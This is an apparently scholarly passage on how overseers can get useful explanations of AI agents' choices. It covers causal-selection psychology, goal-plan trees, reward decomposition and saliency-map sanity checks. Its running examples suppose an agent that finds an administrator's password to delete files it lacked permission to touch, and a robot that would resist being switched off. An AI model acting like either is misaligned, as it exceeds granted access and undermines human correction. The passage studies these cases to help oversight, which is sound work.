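One likely cause is that people usually know, or think they know, their own reasons. Another is that reasons make a person look rational and in control. In the sixth study, observers gave 1.04 reasons on average, but those trying to manage an impression gave 1.81. The second group had no better access to the other person's mind, so an explanation that gives more reasons isn't necessarily better informed.

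A smaller difference, whether the explanation includes a verb such as "thought", may matter more for catching mistakes. A person who has watered the garden tends to say "because the plants were dry", while someone watching tends to say "because she thought the plants were dry". In the first study, people explaining themselves gave an average of 1.20 beliefs without such a verb and 0.24 with one, while observers gave 0.33 and 0.78. Malle and colleagues suggest that people experience their own beliefs as facts about the world, and that leaving out the verb also signals agreement with the belief. An agent that reports on itself this way will write "I deleted the folder because the files were temporary", which states the mistake as a fact. If it instead wrote "I took the name 'Temporary exhibitions' to mean that the files were temporary", it would give the same reason in a form that an overseer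 could check.

### Which of several causes people pick

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and people generally find faulty seals a better explanation than oxygen in the atmosphere. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the oxygen was certainly there, while the seals were only the likely cause, so people evidently don't just choose the most certain cause. Hilton and Slugoski turned Hart and Honoré's legal principle of abnormality into a psychological theory. In their theory, people pick the seals because most shuttles don't have faulty ones.

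In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants considered a story in which Mr Jones dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. They imagined themselves in Mr Jones's family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to change his route if he had taken an unusual one, and his departure time if he had left work early. When participants imagined themselves in the teenager's family, they more often changed what the teenager did. People therefore imagine changing the actions of whoever they are thinking about, as well as whatever was unusual.

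People focus on deliberate acts even when those acts are normal. Girotto and colleagues described a Mr Bianchi, who is delayed by several things, including traffic and his own decision to stop at a bar, and comes home late to find his wife unconscious. She later dies. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, whether or not it was unusual for him. Views about blame also affect judgments of cause. Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, review evidence that a person's likeability affects how far others see them as the cause of a harm. An overseer's sense of what caused a bad outcome may thus partly reflect a view about who deserves blame.

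In later experiments, the preference for abnormal causes reversed when either cause would have been enough. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021) describes videos that Gerstenberg and Icard used, in which two balls roll towards a third. Each must first pass a blocker. One blocker lets balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In one version, both balls have to get through to knock the third ball through a gate, and in the other a single ball is enough. Participants watched both balls get through and chose which one explained the result. They picked the unlikely ball when the result needed both, and the likely ball when one was enough.

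Kirfel and colleagues found the same pattern in their first experiment, in which 89% of participants picked the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary and 32% did when either was enough. The pattern held for broken rules as well as rare events. In half of the conditions, the abnormal cause was an employee who entered an office against the boss's instructions and helped set off a motion detector.

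Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) proposed that people combine how necessary a cause was with how sufficient it was, and weight the two by how normal the cause is. A simple version of the idea is

strength = (1 − *p*) × *N* + *p* × *S*

where *p* is how often the cause normally occurs. *N* is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without the cause, and 0 otherwise. *S* is the chance that the cause would produce the outcome in normal circumstances.

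When the result needs both balls, the unlikely ball scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the likely ball scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. When one ball is enough, neither is necessary (*N* = 0) and each is sufficient (*S* = 1), so the unlikely ball scores 0.2 and the likely ball scores 0.8. In both versions, the order of the scores matches participants' choices.

The deletion at the museum required both the agent's write access and its misreading of a folder name. Suppose the agent always has write access but misreads one in ten old folder names as "temporary".

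| | Score for write access | Score for the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always has access | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.00 |
| The agent has access one night in a hundred, by mistake | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.99 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.90 |

According to the formula, people should pick the misreading as the cause by a wide margin if the access was routine. If the access was a rare mistake, they should slightly favour the access, even though the agent chose between deleting and archiving in the same way in both cases. The formula is one of several competing theories. According to others, people pick the cause that most deserves blame, or the one where it would be best to intervene.

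### What listeners infer from "because"

If speakers choose which causes to mention in a regular way, listeners can use the choice to infer things the speaker hasn't said. In an example from Kirfel and colleagues, Suzy needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is good at one and bad at the other, but not which. Suzy then says she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

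To test this, Kirfel and colleagues told 154 online participants that a man called Ben had watched a scene like the ones with the balls or the office, and had explained the outcome by citing one of its two causes. Participants knew whether the outcome had needed both causes, and judged whether the cause Ben cited was the normal or the abnormal one. On a scale from 0 for certainly normal to 100 for certainly abnormal, their ratings averaged 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough. They mostly assumed that Ben had explained the outcome as they would have.

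A second experiment, with 143 participants, reversed the puzzle. People now knew whether Ben had cited the normal or the abnormal cause, and had to judge whether the outcome had needed both. Their average confidence that it had was 74 out of 100 after he cited the abnormal cause and 27 after he cited the normal one. These answers are close to what Bayes' rule predicts. In this experiment, participants giving their own explanations chose the abnormal cause 87% of the time when both were necessary and 33% of the time when one was enough. A listener who starts out undecided should therefore conclude, on hearing the abnormal cause, that the chance that both were necessary is

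(0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725.

This is how a true explanation that cites a routine precondition can mislead. Suppose an overseer at the museum thinks there is a 5% chance that something was odd about the agent's access that night, and a 95% chance that the odd thing was how it read the label. The agent reports that it deleted the folder because it had write access. In the first experiment, speakers cited the abnormal one of two necessary causes 89% of the time and the normal one 11% of the time. If the overseer expects the agent to explain itself as those speakers did, the chance that the access was odd rises to

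(0.05 × 0.89) / (0.05 × 0.89 + 0.95 × 0.11) ≈ 0.30.

Every statement in the report is true, but the report makes a permissions problem look six times as likely. The overseer may spend the morning checking permissions that were in order while the agent keeps misreading labels.

Citing an unusual factor can also mislead if another factor would have been enough without it. Suppose "Temporary exhibitions" was also large enough to fall under the size rule. If the agent cites only the misreading, and the overseer knows that such misreadings are rare, the second experiment suggests that the overseer will assume the misreading was necessary and conclude that a correct reading would have saved the folder. In fact, the agent would still have deleted it under the size rule.

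These inferences depend on the listener believing that the speaker chose what to mention. Kirfel and colleagues note that someone who always cites abnormal causes gives a listener no evidence about whether both causes were necessary. Similarly, an overseer who knows that a logging tool prints the agent's permissions after every action will infer nothing from them. It would therefore help to list permissions under a separate heading and reserve "because" for what led to the choice. Participants in the experiments also had to pick one of two short explanations, and Ben was presented as a person. Trials in which people judge an AI agent's choices are a better guide to how overseers interpret explanations from machines.

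### When an overseer needs the precondition

Suppose the museum had given its agent permission only to read files, and "Temporary exhibitions" disappeared anyway. Knowing that the agent misread the label would be little help, because that can't explain how it deleted anything without write access. The overseer would need to know whether someone had changed the permissions, or the agent had found an administrator's password or got another program to do the deleting. In this case, "because it had write access" would be new information, and a listener who inferred that the access was unusual would be right.

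Whether an explanation is good also depends on what someone intends to do with it. Leake (1991) criticised theories that judge explanations by the same criteria whatever their purpose. People whose house has been burgled can act on learning that they left a window open, while a full account of the burglar's motives would not make the house safer. Similarly, the museum can change a password before anyone knows why the agent used it.

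An agent that found a password and used it to delete a folder chose to create the precondition for its own action. It could have stopped and reported that it lacked permission. Changing the password prevents the agent from using it again. To know whether the agent will look for another way to get access, the overseer has to ask why it used the password instead of reporting the problem.

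## Explanations computed from an agent's own goals, plans and values

An overseer who asks why an agent used a password it had found usually has to infer the answer from what the agent did. But some agents have a decision procedure that their designers wrote down, so a program can look up the goals, rules and preferences that produced an action. These agents show how clearly preconditions can be distinguished from reasons when the whole decision procedure is visible.

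### Filtering a goal-plan tree

Winikoff's method explains what belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents do. These agents choose actions using stored beliefs, goals and plans. The method represents the plans as a *goal-plan tree*, with a main goal at the top and actions at the bottom. The agent must carry out every branch below some goals, but picks only one branch below others. Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can perform it.

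In Winikoff's main example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has poor free coffee but requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has decent free coffee when she is in the office. A shop sells good, expensive coffee. In this case, Ann is out, both cards are available, and the agent has money. The agent gets its own card and goes to the kitchen.

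Winikoff's algorithm explains why the agent fetched its own card by moving up the tree from that action and collecting the goals above it, the relevant beliefs, and the agent's *valuings*, which are preferences for the branch it took over others that were open. Winikoff uses beliefs about preconditions and about the conditions on the branches taken to explain why the agent was able to act, and uses valuings and beliefs about failed conditions on other branches to explain why it chose as it did.

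| Factor | What it explains | Kept if the foil is fetching the colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | The goal | No |
| A staff card was available | Being able to act | No |
| The agent had its own card | Being able to act | Yes |
| Ann was out | The choice | No |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The choice | No |
| The agent preferred its own card to the colleague's | The choice | Yes |

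When the person asking names a foil, the algorithm cuts the six factors to two. It finds the lowest goal that the action and the foil share, which here is getting a staff card. It keeps the choice made at that goal and drops the goals, conditions and choices above it, because they would have been the same whichever card the agent fetched. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about this step was not questioning the earlier ones.

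One of the two remaining factors, that the agent had its own card, is a precondition. The algorithm keeps it because the agent could have carried out the foil, fetching a colleague's card, without having its own. Lipton's condition would exclude it because its obvious counterpart, the availability of the colleague's card, also held. The precondition is also redundant, because the algorithm reports a valuing only if the rejected branch was open. Anyone told that the agent fetched its own card because it preferred that card can therefore infer that both cards were available. An explainer built to expose bad preferences could leave out any precondition whose counterpart for the foil also held.

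If the colleague's card had been missing, the algorithm would have reported that fact instead of the preference. Winikoff gives a similar example of a robot that mixes pancake batter by hand because it has no mixer. An overseer learns from this explanation that the robot had no choice between the two methods, so there is no preference to criticise.

The filter is coarse because it selects factors by their position in the tree. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of going to the shop, the lowest common goal is now getting coffee, at the top of the tree, so the rules remove nothing and the explanation includes all six factors. Yet Ann's absence and the agent's preference between cards have no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

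Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones on 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes, a maximum depth of five, and two to five branches under each goal. These settings imitate a published 22-node tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, the program compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each valid foil. When full explanations had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter on two trees from the Intention Progression Competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

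A short explanation is useful only if it includes the right factor. In another of Winikoff's examples, a search-and-rescue drone with a low battery has agreed to guide a rescuer, but flies towards a charging station. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive explanation takes charging as the foil, and gives only the fact that the drone was not yet at the station. This is correct, but few people would ask why the drone was flying to the station instead of charging. Someone worried about the rescuer would want to know why the drone didn't start guiding, and the low battery explains that. Winikoff suspects that a similar mismatch is one reason why people in a trial did not always prefer the contrastive version.

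### Steps that make other steps possible or necessary

Many robots plan a whole sequence of actions before they start. Explanation tools often describe such a plan by its *causal links*. A causal link runs from one action to a later one when the earlier action brings about a fact that the later one needs, and nothing in between undoes it. The tools usually word this as the robot doing the first action in order to make the second possible. Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, show that this wording can get the purpose backwards.

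In their example, a robot must serve a coke from the fridge and leave the fridge stocked. The fridge has room for only one coke, so the robot can refill it only when it is empty. The robot serves the coke, which empties the fridge, and then refills it. Serving makes refilling possible, so there is a causal link between the two, and a tool that uses the standard wording will report that the robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge later. But the empty fridge was a side effect of serving the coke, which the robot then had to repair.

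Lindner and Olz fix this by taking a fact that holds just before some step of the plan and asking what would have followed if it had been false.

- The fact is a *demander* of the step if, had it been false at that moment, the robot could have reached its goal with only some of the later steps, or none of them.
- The fact is an *enabler* of the step if the step needs it as a precondition. It is a *proper enabler* if it is not also a demander.

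The empty fridge is an enabler of refilling. It is also a demander of refilling, because the robot could have stopped after serving if the fridge had still been full. The coke that was in the fridge at the start is a proper enabler of serving, because if it had been missing, the remaining step of refilling the fridge would still have left the person without a drink.

The definition also covers connections that causal links leave out. For example, a robot might pass too close to someone and then apologize. A robot can apologize at any time, so the apology has no preconditions and no causal link leads to it. But the robot could have skipped the apology if it had not violated the norm about personal space, so the violation is a demander.

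Whether a fact is a demander can depend entirely on the goal. Suppose a robot carries a chair from an office into a hallway. If the goal was to have a chair in the hallway, the fact that the chair was in the office only enabled the move, but if the goal was to clear the office, that fact demanded the move. A log of the robot's actions and their conditions would be the same in both cases.

Separating the two kinds of fact is more useful to an overseer than a list that mixes them, but the explanation always compares taking the step with leaving it out. In the museum example, write access would be a proper enabler of the deletion and the shortage of space would be a demander. The shortage was just as much a reason to archive, so neither fact explains the bad choice to delete instead.

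The definition is also a removal test, so it fails under overdetermination. If a robot apologises once for both passing too close and blocking a door, neither offence counts as a demander, because the other would still call for the apology. Lindner and Olz leave open a related case, in which a robot serves both coffee and water when either would have met the goal of serving a drink.

Finding demanders takes more computation than finding causal links. Lindner and Olz prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every long plan. Short plans can still be explained quickly. It took 120 milliseconds to work out the links and the sentences for a robot that asks someone to open a lab door, drives through and asks them to close it.

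### When enabling is the reason

Sometimes an agent acts because the action will make another one possible. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player must build barracks before training marines, and needs marines to attack. An explanation of why an agent built barracks should therefore mention the marines. Psychologists call this pattern, in which A enables B and B causes C, an *opportunity chain*. Madumal and colleagues (2020) base explanations on it in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

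This is consistent with the proof that preconditions carry no information about a choice. Having the resources to build barracks is a precondition of building them, but it doesn't explain why the agent built them. The opportunity to produce marines, which the barracks create, can explain it. Similarly, the administrator's password was a precondition of deleting the folder, and the agent used the password in order to delete the folder. However, an opportunity is a decisive reason only if the foil would not have offered it too. If the agent could have put the barracks in either of two places, the marines don't explain why it chose one site over the other.

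Definitions of causation follow the same chain in the other direction. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) builds on a definition in which the action that directly brings about an effect is its primary cause, and earlier actions that supplied the preconditions for the primary cause are also causes. By this definition, the administrator who gave the museum's agent write access helped to cause the deletion. But the definition doesn't identify the administrator's purpose in granting access, which may have been to let the agent archive files.

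Madumal and colleagues explain the actions of agents that learned by trial and error and have no stored plans. In place of plans, their method combines a graph of how actions affect the game, a decision tree that imitates the agent's choices, and a small neural network that predicts which later action the current one will enable. One explanation it produces is that the agent trained marines because it had fewer units than the optimal 18 and needed them to attack.

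An earlier version of the method modelled only the game. According to Madumal and colleagues, its explanations showed what made an action sensible, but not what had led the agent to pick it. An overseer looking for bad choices needs to distinguish the two, because a bad choice is one where the agent's reason differs from a good reason. The newer version therefore includes the decision tree, which learns from records of what the agent did.

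The reliability of the explanation then depends on how well the tree imitates the agent. The tree predicted the agent's next action 97% of the time in StarCraft II and in a pole-balancing task, but only 73% of the time for a simulated moon lander and 68% for a two-legged walker. When the tree predicts the wrong action, the reasons drawn from it are not the agent's. Even when it predicts correctly, it may have relied on different features of the situation than the agent did. And a tree that is right 97% of the time could still be wrong about the few unusual decisions that an overseer most wants explained.

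### Weighing advantages against disadvantages

Many trained agents choose by *Q-value*, the total future reward an agent expects from taking a given action in a given state. A single number doesn't show what the agent hoped to gain or was willing to lose. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into named types and train the agent to estimate a Q-value for each type *c*. The overall Q-value of action *a* in state *s* is their sum:

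Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q_c(*s*, *a*)

To explain why the agent preferred action *a*₁ to a foil *a*₂, they subtract one from the other, type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(*s*, *a*₁) − Q_c(*s*, *a*₂)

Positive differences are advantages of the chosen action and negative ones are disadvantages. Whatever both actions would earn equally cancels out.

Suppose the museum's agent weighed rewards instead of following a rule about labels. For "Temporary exhibitions", it compared deleting with archiving as follows.

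| Reward type | Deleting minus archiving |
|---|---|
| Lower storage cost | +6 |
| Less time spent | +3 |
| Risk of losing files that people need | −4 |
| Poorer record of changes | −1 |

Agents with a dozen reward types produce long tables, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In this example, the disadvantages total 5 and the advantage in storage cost is 6, so the positive part includes storage cost and leaves out the time saved.

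The negative part contains the disadvantages that made those advantages necessary. The method adds up all the selected advantages except the smallest, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds this sum. Here only one advantage is selected, so the sum is 0. Either disadvantage alone exceeds 0, and the method breaks the tie by selecting the larger, which is 4. The resulting explanation is that the agent deleted the folder to save on storage, despite some risk of losing files that people need.

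If the disadvantages had been 5 and 2, totaling 7, the agent would have needed both advantages (6 + 3 = 9) to outweigh them. Without the 3, the advantages total 6, which the two disadvantages exceed together but not individually. The explanation would therefore include all four entries.

Anyone at the museum could object to this explanation, because 4 is obviously too low for the risk of losing six years of loan agreements. If the agent had put the risk at 40, archiving would have won by 32 points. But the explanation doesn't show why the agent put the risk at 4. The agent may have misread the folder's name, or the designers may have set too low a penalty for lost files, and the museum would need to know which.

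A sufficient reason is also not always decisive. Suppose the time saved had been worth 6 as well. Either advantage would then outweigh the disadvantages, and the method would report only one, breaking the tie alphabetically. If it reported storage cost and the museum responded by making storage free, the agent would keep deleting folders to save time. The museum would have avoided this mistake if it had seen the full table of differences.

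The numbers also have to describe what the agent will really do next. An older training method called HRA updates the estimate for each reward type towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(*s*′, *a*′)

where r_c is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over the next actions *a*′. This assumes that from then on the agent will act only for the sake of type *c*. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use

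r_c + γ Q_c(*s*′, *a*⁺)

where *a*⁺ is the next action with the highest total Q-value. They prove that when the agent keeps its estimates in a table, this converges to the correct value for every type.

The difference showed up in a small grid game with treasure, gold, monsters and cliffs. An agent trained with HRA stopped in the square below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Its Q-values for each type of reward showed that it expected extra gold from every move except the one that took the treasure and ended the game. HRA had estimated the gold as if the agent would go for the gold next, and the treasure as if it would go for the treasure.

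In a moon-landing simulation, the decomposition exposed a weakness in agents that performed well. Near the landing pad, their choices depended almost entirely on *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning (here, for moving slowly and being near the pad), and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Because these agents landed safely, nobody would have noticed this by watching them. This is good evidence that explanations based on an agent's own values can reveal a fault before it causes a bad choice. But it comes from case studies in which the method's developers examined simple agents, so it doesn't establish how often other people would spot such faults.

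Reward decomposition has since become a common approach. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 10 methods that explain actions by expected rewards, many of them through decomposition, and 16 that use expected future states. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds the time at which the agent expects each type of reward. In the museum example, this would separate this month's saving on storage from a loss that is discovered when a lender asks for its contract.

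### Running the foil

If an agent follows explicit rules, a program can also force the agent to take the foil and check what goes wrong. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does this for an agent that schedules nurses. The agent looks for the timetable with the lowest total penalty. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse.

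When a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off, the program forbids that day off, solves the problem again and reports any new penalties. The new timetable breaks a rule that Zelda's first weekly day off should be a Saturday. That rule is a decisive reason in the full sense, because the program has established that the alternative would break it.

Another question was why a nurse called Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February. The solver hadn't finished its search after five seconds, so the program stopped it and used the latest timetable it had found. That timetable put a nurse called Yanni on a night shift, against Yanni's preference. The explanation was that "all possible schedules" with Howard on the day shift would violate a policy, with a note that other schedules might violate different ones. An unfinished search can't support this claim, because there might have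 been a timetable that gave Howard the shift and broke no rules, in which case only chance kept Howard off it. Even with complete knowledge of an agent's rules, an explanation can be wrong if working out the foil takes too long.

### Agents with no such structure

Most agents that run on language models have no goal-plan tree, no list of penalties and no labelled rewards. The method that carries over to them most easily is comparing options and discarding what they share. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, train a neural network to predict only how the consequences of the available actions differ. They prove that this loses nothing needed for choosing. If part of the future is the same whatever the agent does, removing it changes the value of every action by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

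The network was trained on simulator runs that started from the same state and used the same random events, with only the first action changed. It was then tested on simulated machines, with a large amount of irrelevant variation mixed into its observations, and compared with a network of the same design that predicted the whole future.

| Task | Best action found: differences only | Best action found: whole future | Chance |
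|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 99.98% | 25% | 33% |
| Reaching with an arm | 96% | 26% | 20% |
| Running | 64% | 27% | 20% |
| Walking | 31% | 30% | 20% |

Both networks failed on the walking task, which Chen and colleagues attribute to using a network too small for such varied movements. Their method isn't an explanation tool, and it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. But the results suggest that shared facts hinder machines that predict an agent's options as well as people who read about those options.

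An outside observer can also test an agent's purpose. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure of the money anyway. He would still burn it down if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction was a side effect.

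This definition covers opportunity chains too. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would skip any step whose result was guaranteed. An overseer could test the agent that used an administrator's password by making the folder disappear anyway and checking whether the agent still uses the password. Ward and colleagues show that behaviour reveals intention if the agent adapts optimally to such changes and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. An agent that used passwords out of habit would fail this condition, and would seem to want the password for its own sake.

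Some learned agents have plans that nobody built into them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained simple classifiers to predict where the agent would step and which way it would push each box from its internal state. These classifiers did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Bush and colleagues could also make the agent form and carry out a different plan by altering its internal state, which showed that the plans helped produce its moves.

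In one puzzle, the agent's internal plan began with an obvious route that would not have worked, then changed to a longer one. This is valuable evidence for an overseer because it shows an alternative that the agent considered and dropped. But Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance which concepts the agent might plan with. Squares and directions are natural guesses for a game on a grid, but it is much less clear what to look for in an agent that manages a museum's files.

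Another option is to build the missing structure around a language model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes agents in which a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions of a BDI agent, while the BDI structure serves as an explainable "skeleton". If the museum's agent worked this way, its records could show that it had write access, that the archive had room, and that it selected deletion when both plans were available. Winikoff's coffee agent also has its preferences written down, so a program can look up why it chose one available branch over another. But in the combined design, the language model makes that choice and the BDI structure records only the result.

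## Tests of saliency maps and other input attributions

When researchers can't look up why a model chose an action, they can instead measure which parts of its input the choice depended on. The result, a *saliency map*, may be a picture or a list of scores. Researchers built most of these methods for image classifiers, then applied them to game-playing agents and language models.

### How a map is made

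A network computes a score for each possible output and usually gives the one with the highest score. The simplest map is the *gradient*, which measures how fast one of those scores, S, changes when each part of the input x changes slightly:

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

For a picture, the gradient gives one number per pixel. Several methods adjust these numbers. *Gradient × input* multiplies each one by the pixel's own value. *Integrated Gradients* adds up gradients over a series of faded copies of the picture. *Guided Backpropagation* discards negative values while passing back through the network, which makes the map look cleaner.

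To make a *perturbation map*, an engineer covers, blurs or removes one part of the input at a time and records how much the output changes. This in effect applies the removal test to pixels or words. The method needs no access to the network's internals, so it works on any agent that the engineer can rerun.

Both kinds of map can be accurate and still answer the wrong question. Suppose the museum's agent scored its options by these formulas, where W is 1 if it has write access and L is 1 if it reads the label as "temporary":

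delete = 5W + 3L

archive = 5W + 1

do nothing = 4

When the agent has write access and misreads the label, deleting the folder scores 8, archiving it scores 6 and doing nothing scores 4, so the agent deletes it. If the agent reads the label correctly, the scores are 5, 6 and 4, and it archives the folder. If it misreads the label but lacks write access, they are 3, 1 and 4, and it does nothing. The gradient of the deletion score is 5 for write access and 3 for the label, and setting each factor to zero lowers the score by the same amounts. A map based on either method would therefore rank write access first, although archiving needs write access just as much as deletion does.

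### Scrambling the network

A more basic worry is that a map might not depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with random ones. They started at the output layer and worked back toward the input, comparing the map with the original after each step. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others as trained. Their networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

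Gradient maps changed a lot when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. In Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps, the bird in a photograph was still recognizable after several rounds of randomization, but the areas that counted for and against the output had changed almost at once.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient maps again differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the output, even though the network had learned nothing that helped it classify new digits.

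Scrambling a network's weights changes how it processes a picture. If the saliency map stays the same, it carries no information about which output the network gave, so it can't show what caused that output. Preconditions have the same weakness, since they hold whether the agent deletes or archives.

Such a map can still look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compared several maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network, and found them very similar. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted will easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

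A gradient × input map of a handwritten digit will trace the digit even if the gradient is noise. The background is black, which the computer stores as zero, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives zero everywhere except on the digit.

### Asking about a different output

Another test leaves the network unchanged and produces a map for an output the network didn't give. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) compared maps for the correct class of a photograph with maps for a random class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, one group of methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one case, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same. Such a map can't explain why the network answered "cat" rather than "dog", even if it highlights a cat.

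Sixt and colleagues traced the problem to how these methods work backwards from the output. Many of them multiply by one matrix per layer, and the matrices contain no negative numbers. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Whatever vector v the calculation starts from, the result is then

Cv = (γᵀv) c

The user's choice of class is encoded in v, but v now affects only the size of the result, not its direction c. Software rescales maps before displaying them, which removes even that difference. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, was the only method of this family to pass.

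Some researchers had tried to fix the problem by subtracting one class's map from another's. According to Sixt and colleagues, this makes the maps more sensitive to the class but doesn't fix the underlying fault. Subtracting the maps can show only those differences between classes that the method has preserved.

They also found that a bug in the code Adebayo and colleagues used had kept Guided Backpropagation maps identical even after the scrambling reached the network's early layers. With the bug fixed, the maps still did not depend on the last layer, which determines the output.

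### What passing and failing these tests can show

A method may fail the scrambling test because of the pictures used in it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. The correct map would then be the same for both.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which pictures were incomplete. In another, they paired two photographs and trained a network to label the pair by one, which showed something like an espresso or a banana, and ignore the other, which showed something like a baboon or a payphone. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and for the trained network it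 highlighted the photograph that determined the label.

This is compatible with the finding about cats and dogs, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, while Sixt and colleagues compared maps for different outputs of the same network. A map can reflect what a network has learned to look at and still be the same for every output the network might give. An overseer usually has one agent and wants to know why it took one action rather than another, so the test by Sixt and colleagues is closer to what they need.

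Passing the scrambling test can also mean very little, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If a method outputs random noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is small. Noise therefore gets an excellent score, because it never resembles the original map. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps to explain why they do so well.

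A good map should also stay partly the same when some of a network's layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't make the lake affect the output, so the lake should stay dark on the map even after those upper layers are scrambled. Some networks have connections that carry signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its output scores stayed close to the originals, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too.

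Binder and colleagues then blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation, which does badly when the weights are random, picked out regions with more influence than those the plain gradient picked out. They concluded that randomizing the weights should serve only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map depends on them, not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

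A map can clearly pass the test without separating reasons from preconditions. The gradient of the museum agent's deletion score would pass because it would change when new weights replaced the 5 and the 3, but the original gradient would still rank write access above the label.

Researchers still use randomisation to screen new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image network. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports correlations of −0.18 to 0.30 between original and scrambled maps, except for one of 0.92 when only a single layer was randomised. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that this exception could mean either that the map is insensitive to the layer or that the layer hardly affects the output.

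*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) takes a similar approach to interpreting a model's neurons. It sets nine checks, but only two can stop a researcher from going ahead. Those two test whether the result differs from what the arithmetic or the sampling alone would produce. The other seven describe the limits within which the interpretation holds.

### Claims about Atari agents

People use saliency maps to explain the whole strategies of game-playing agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

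Atrey and colleagues tested some explanations of this kind using versions of Atari games in which they could edit the state of play. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. If the highlighting reflected a general skill at aiming for tunnels, it should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the highlighting weakened when they moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

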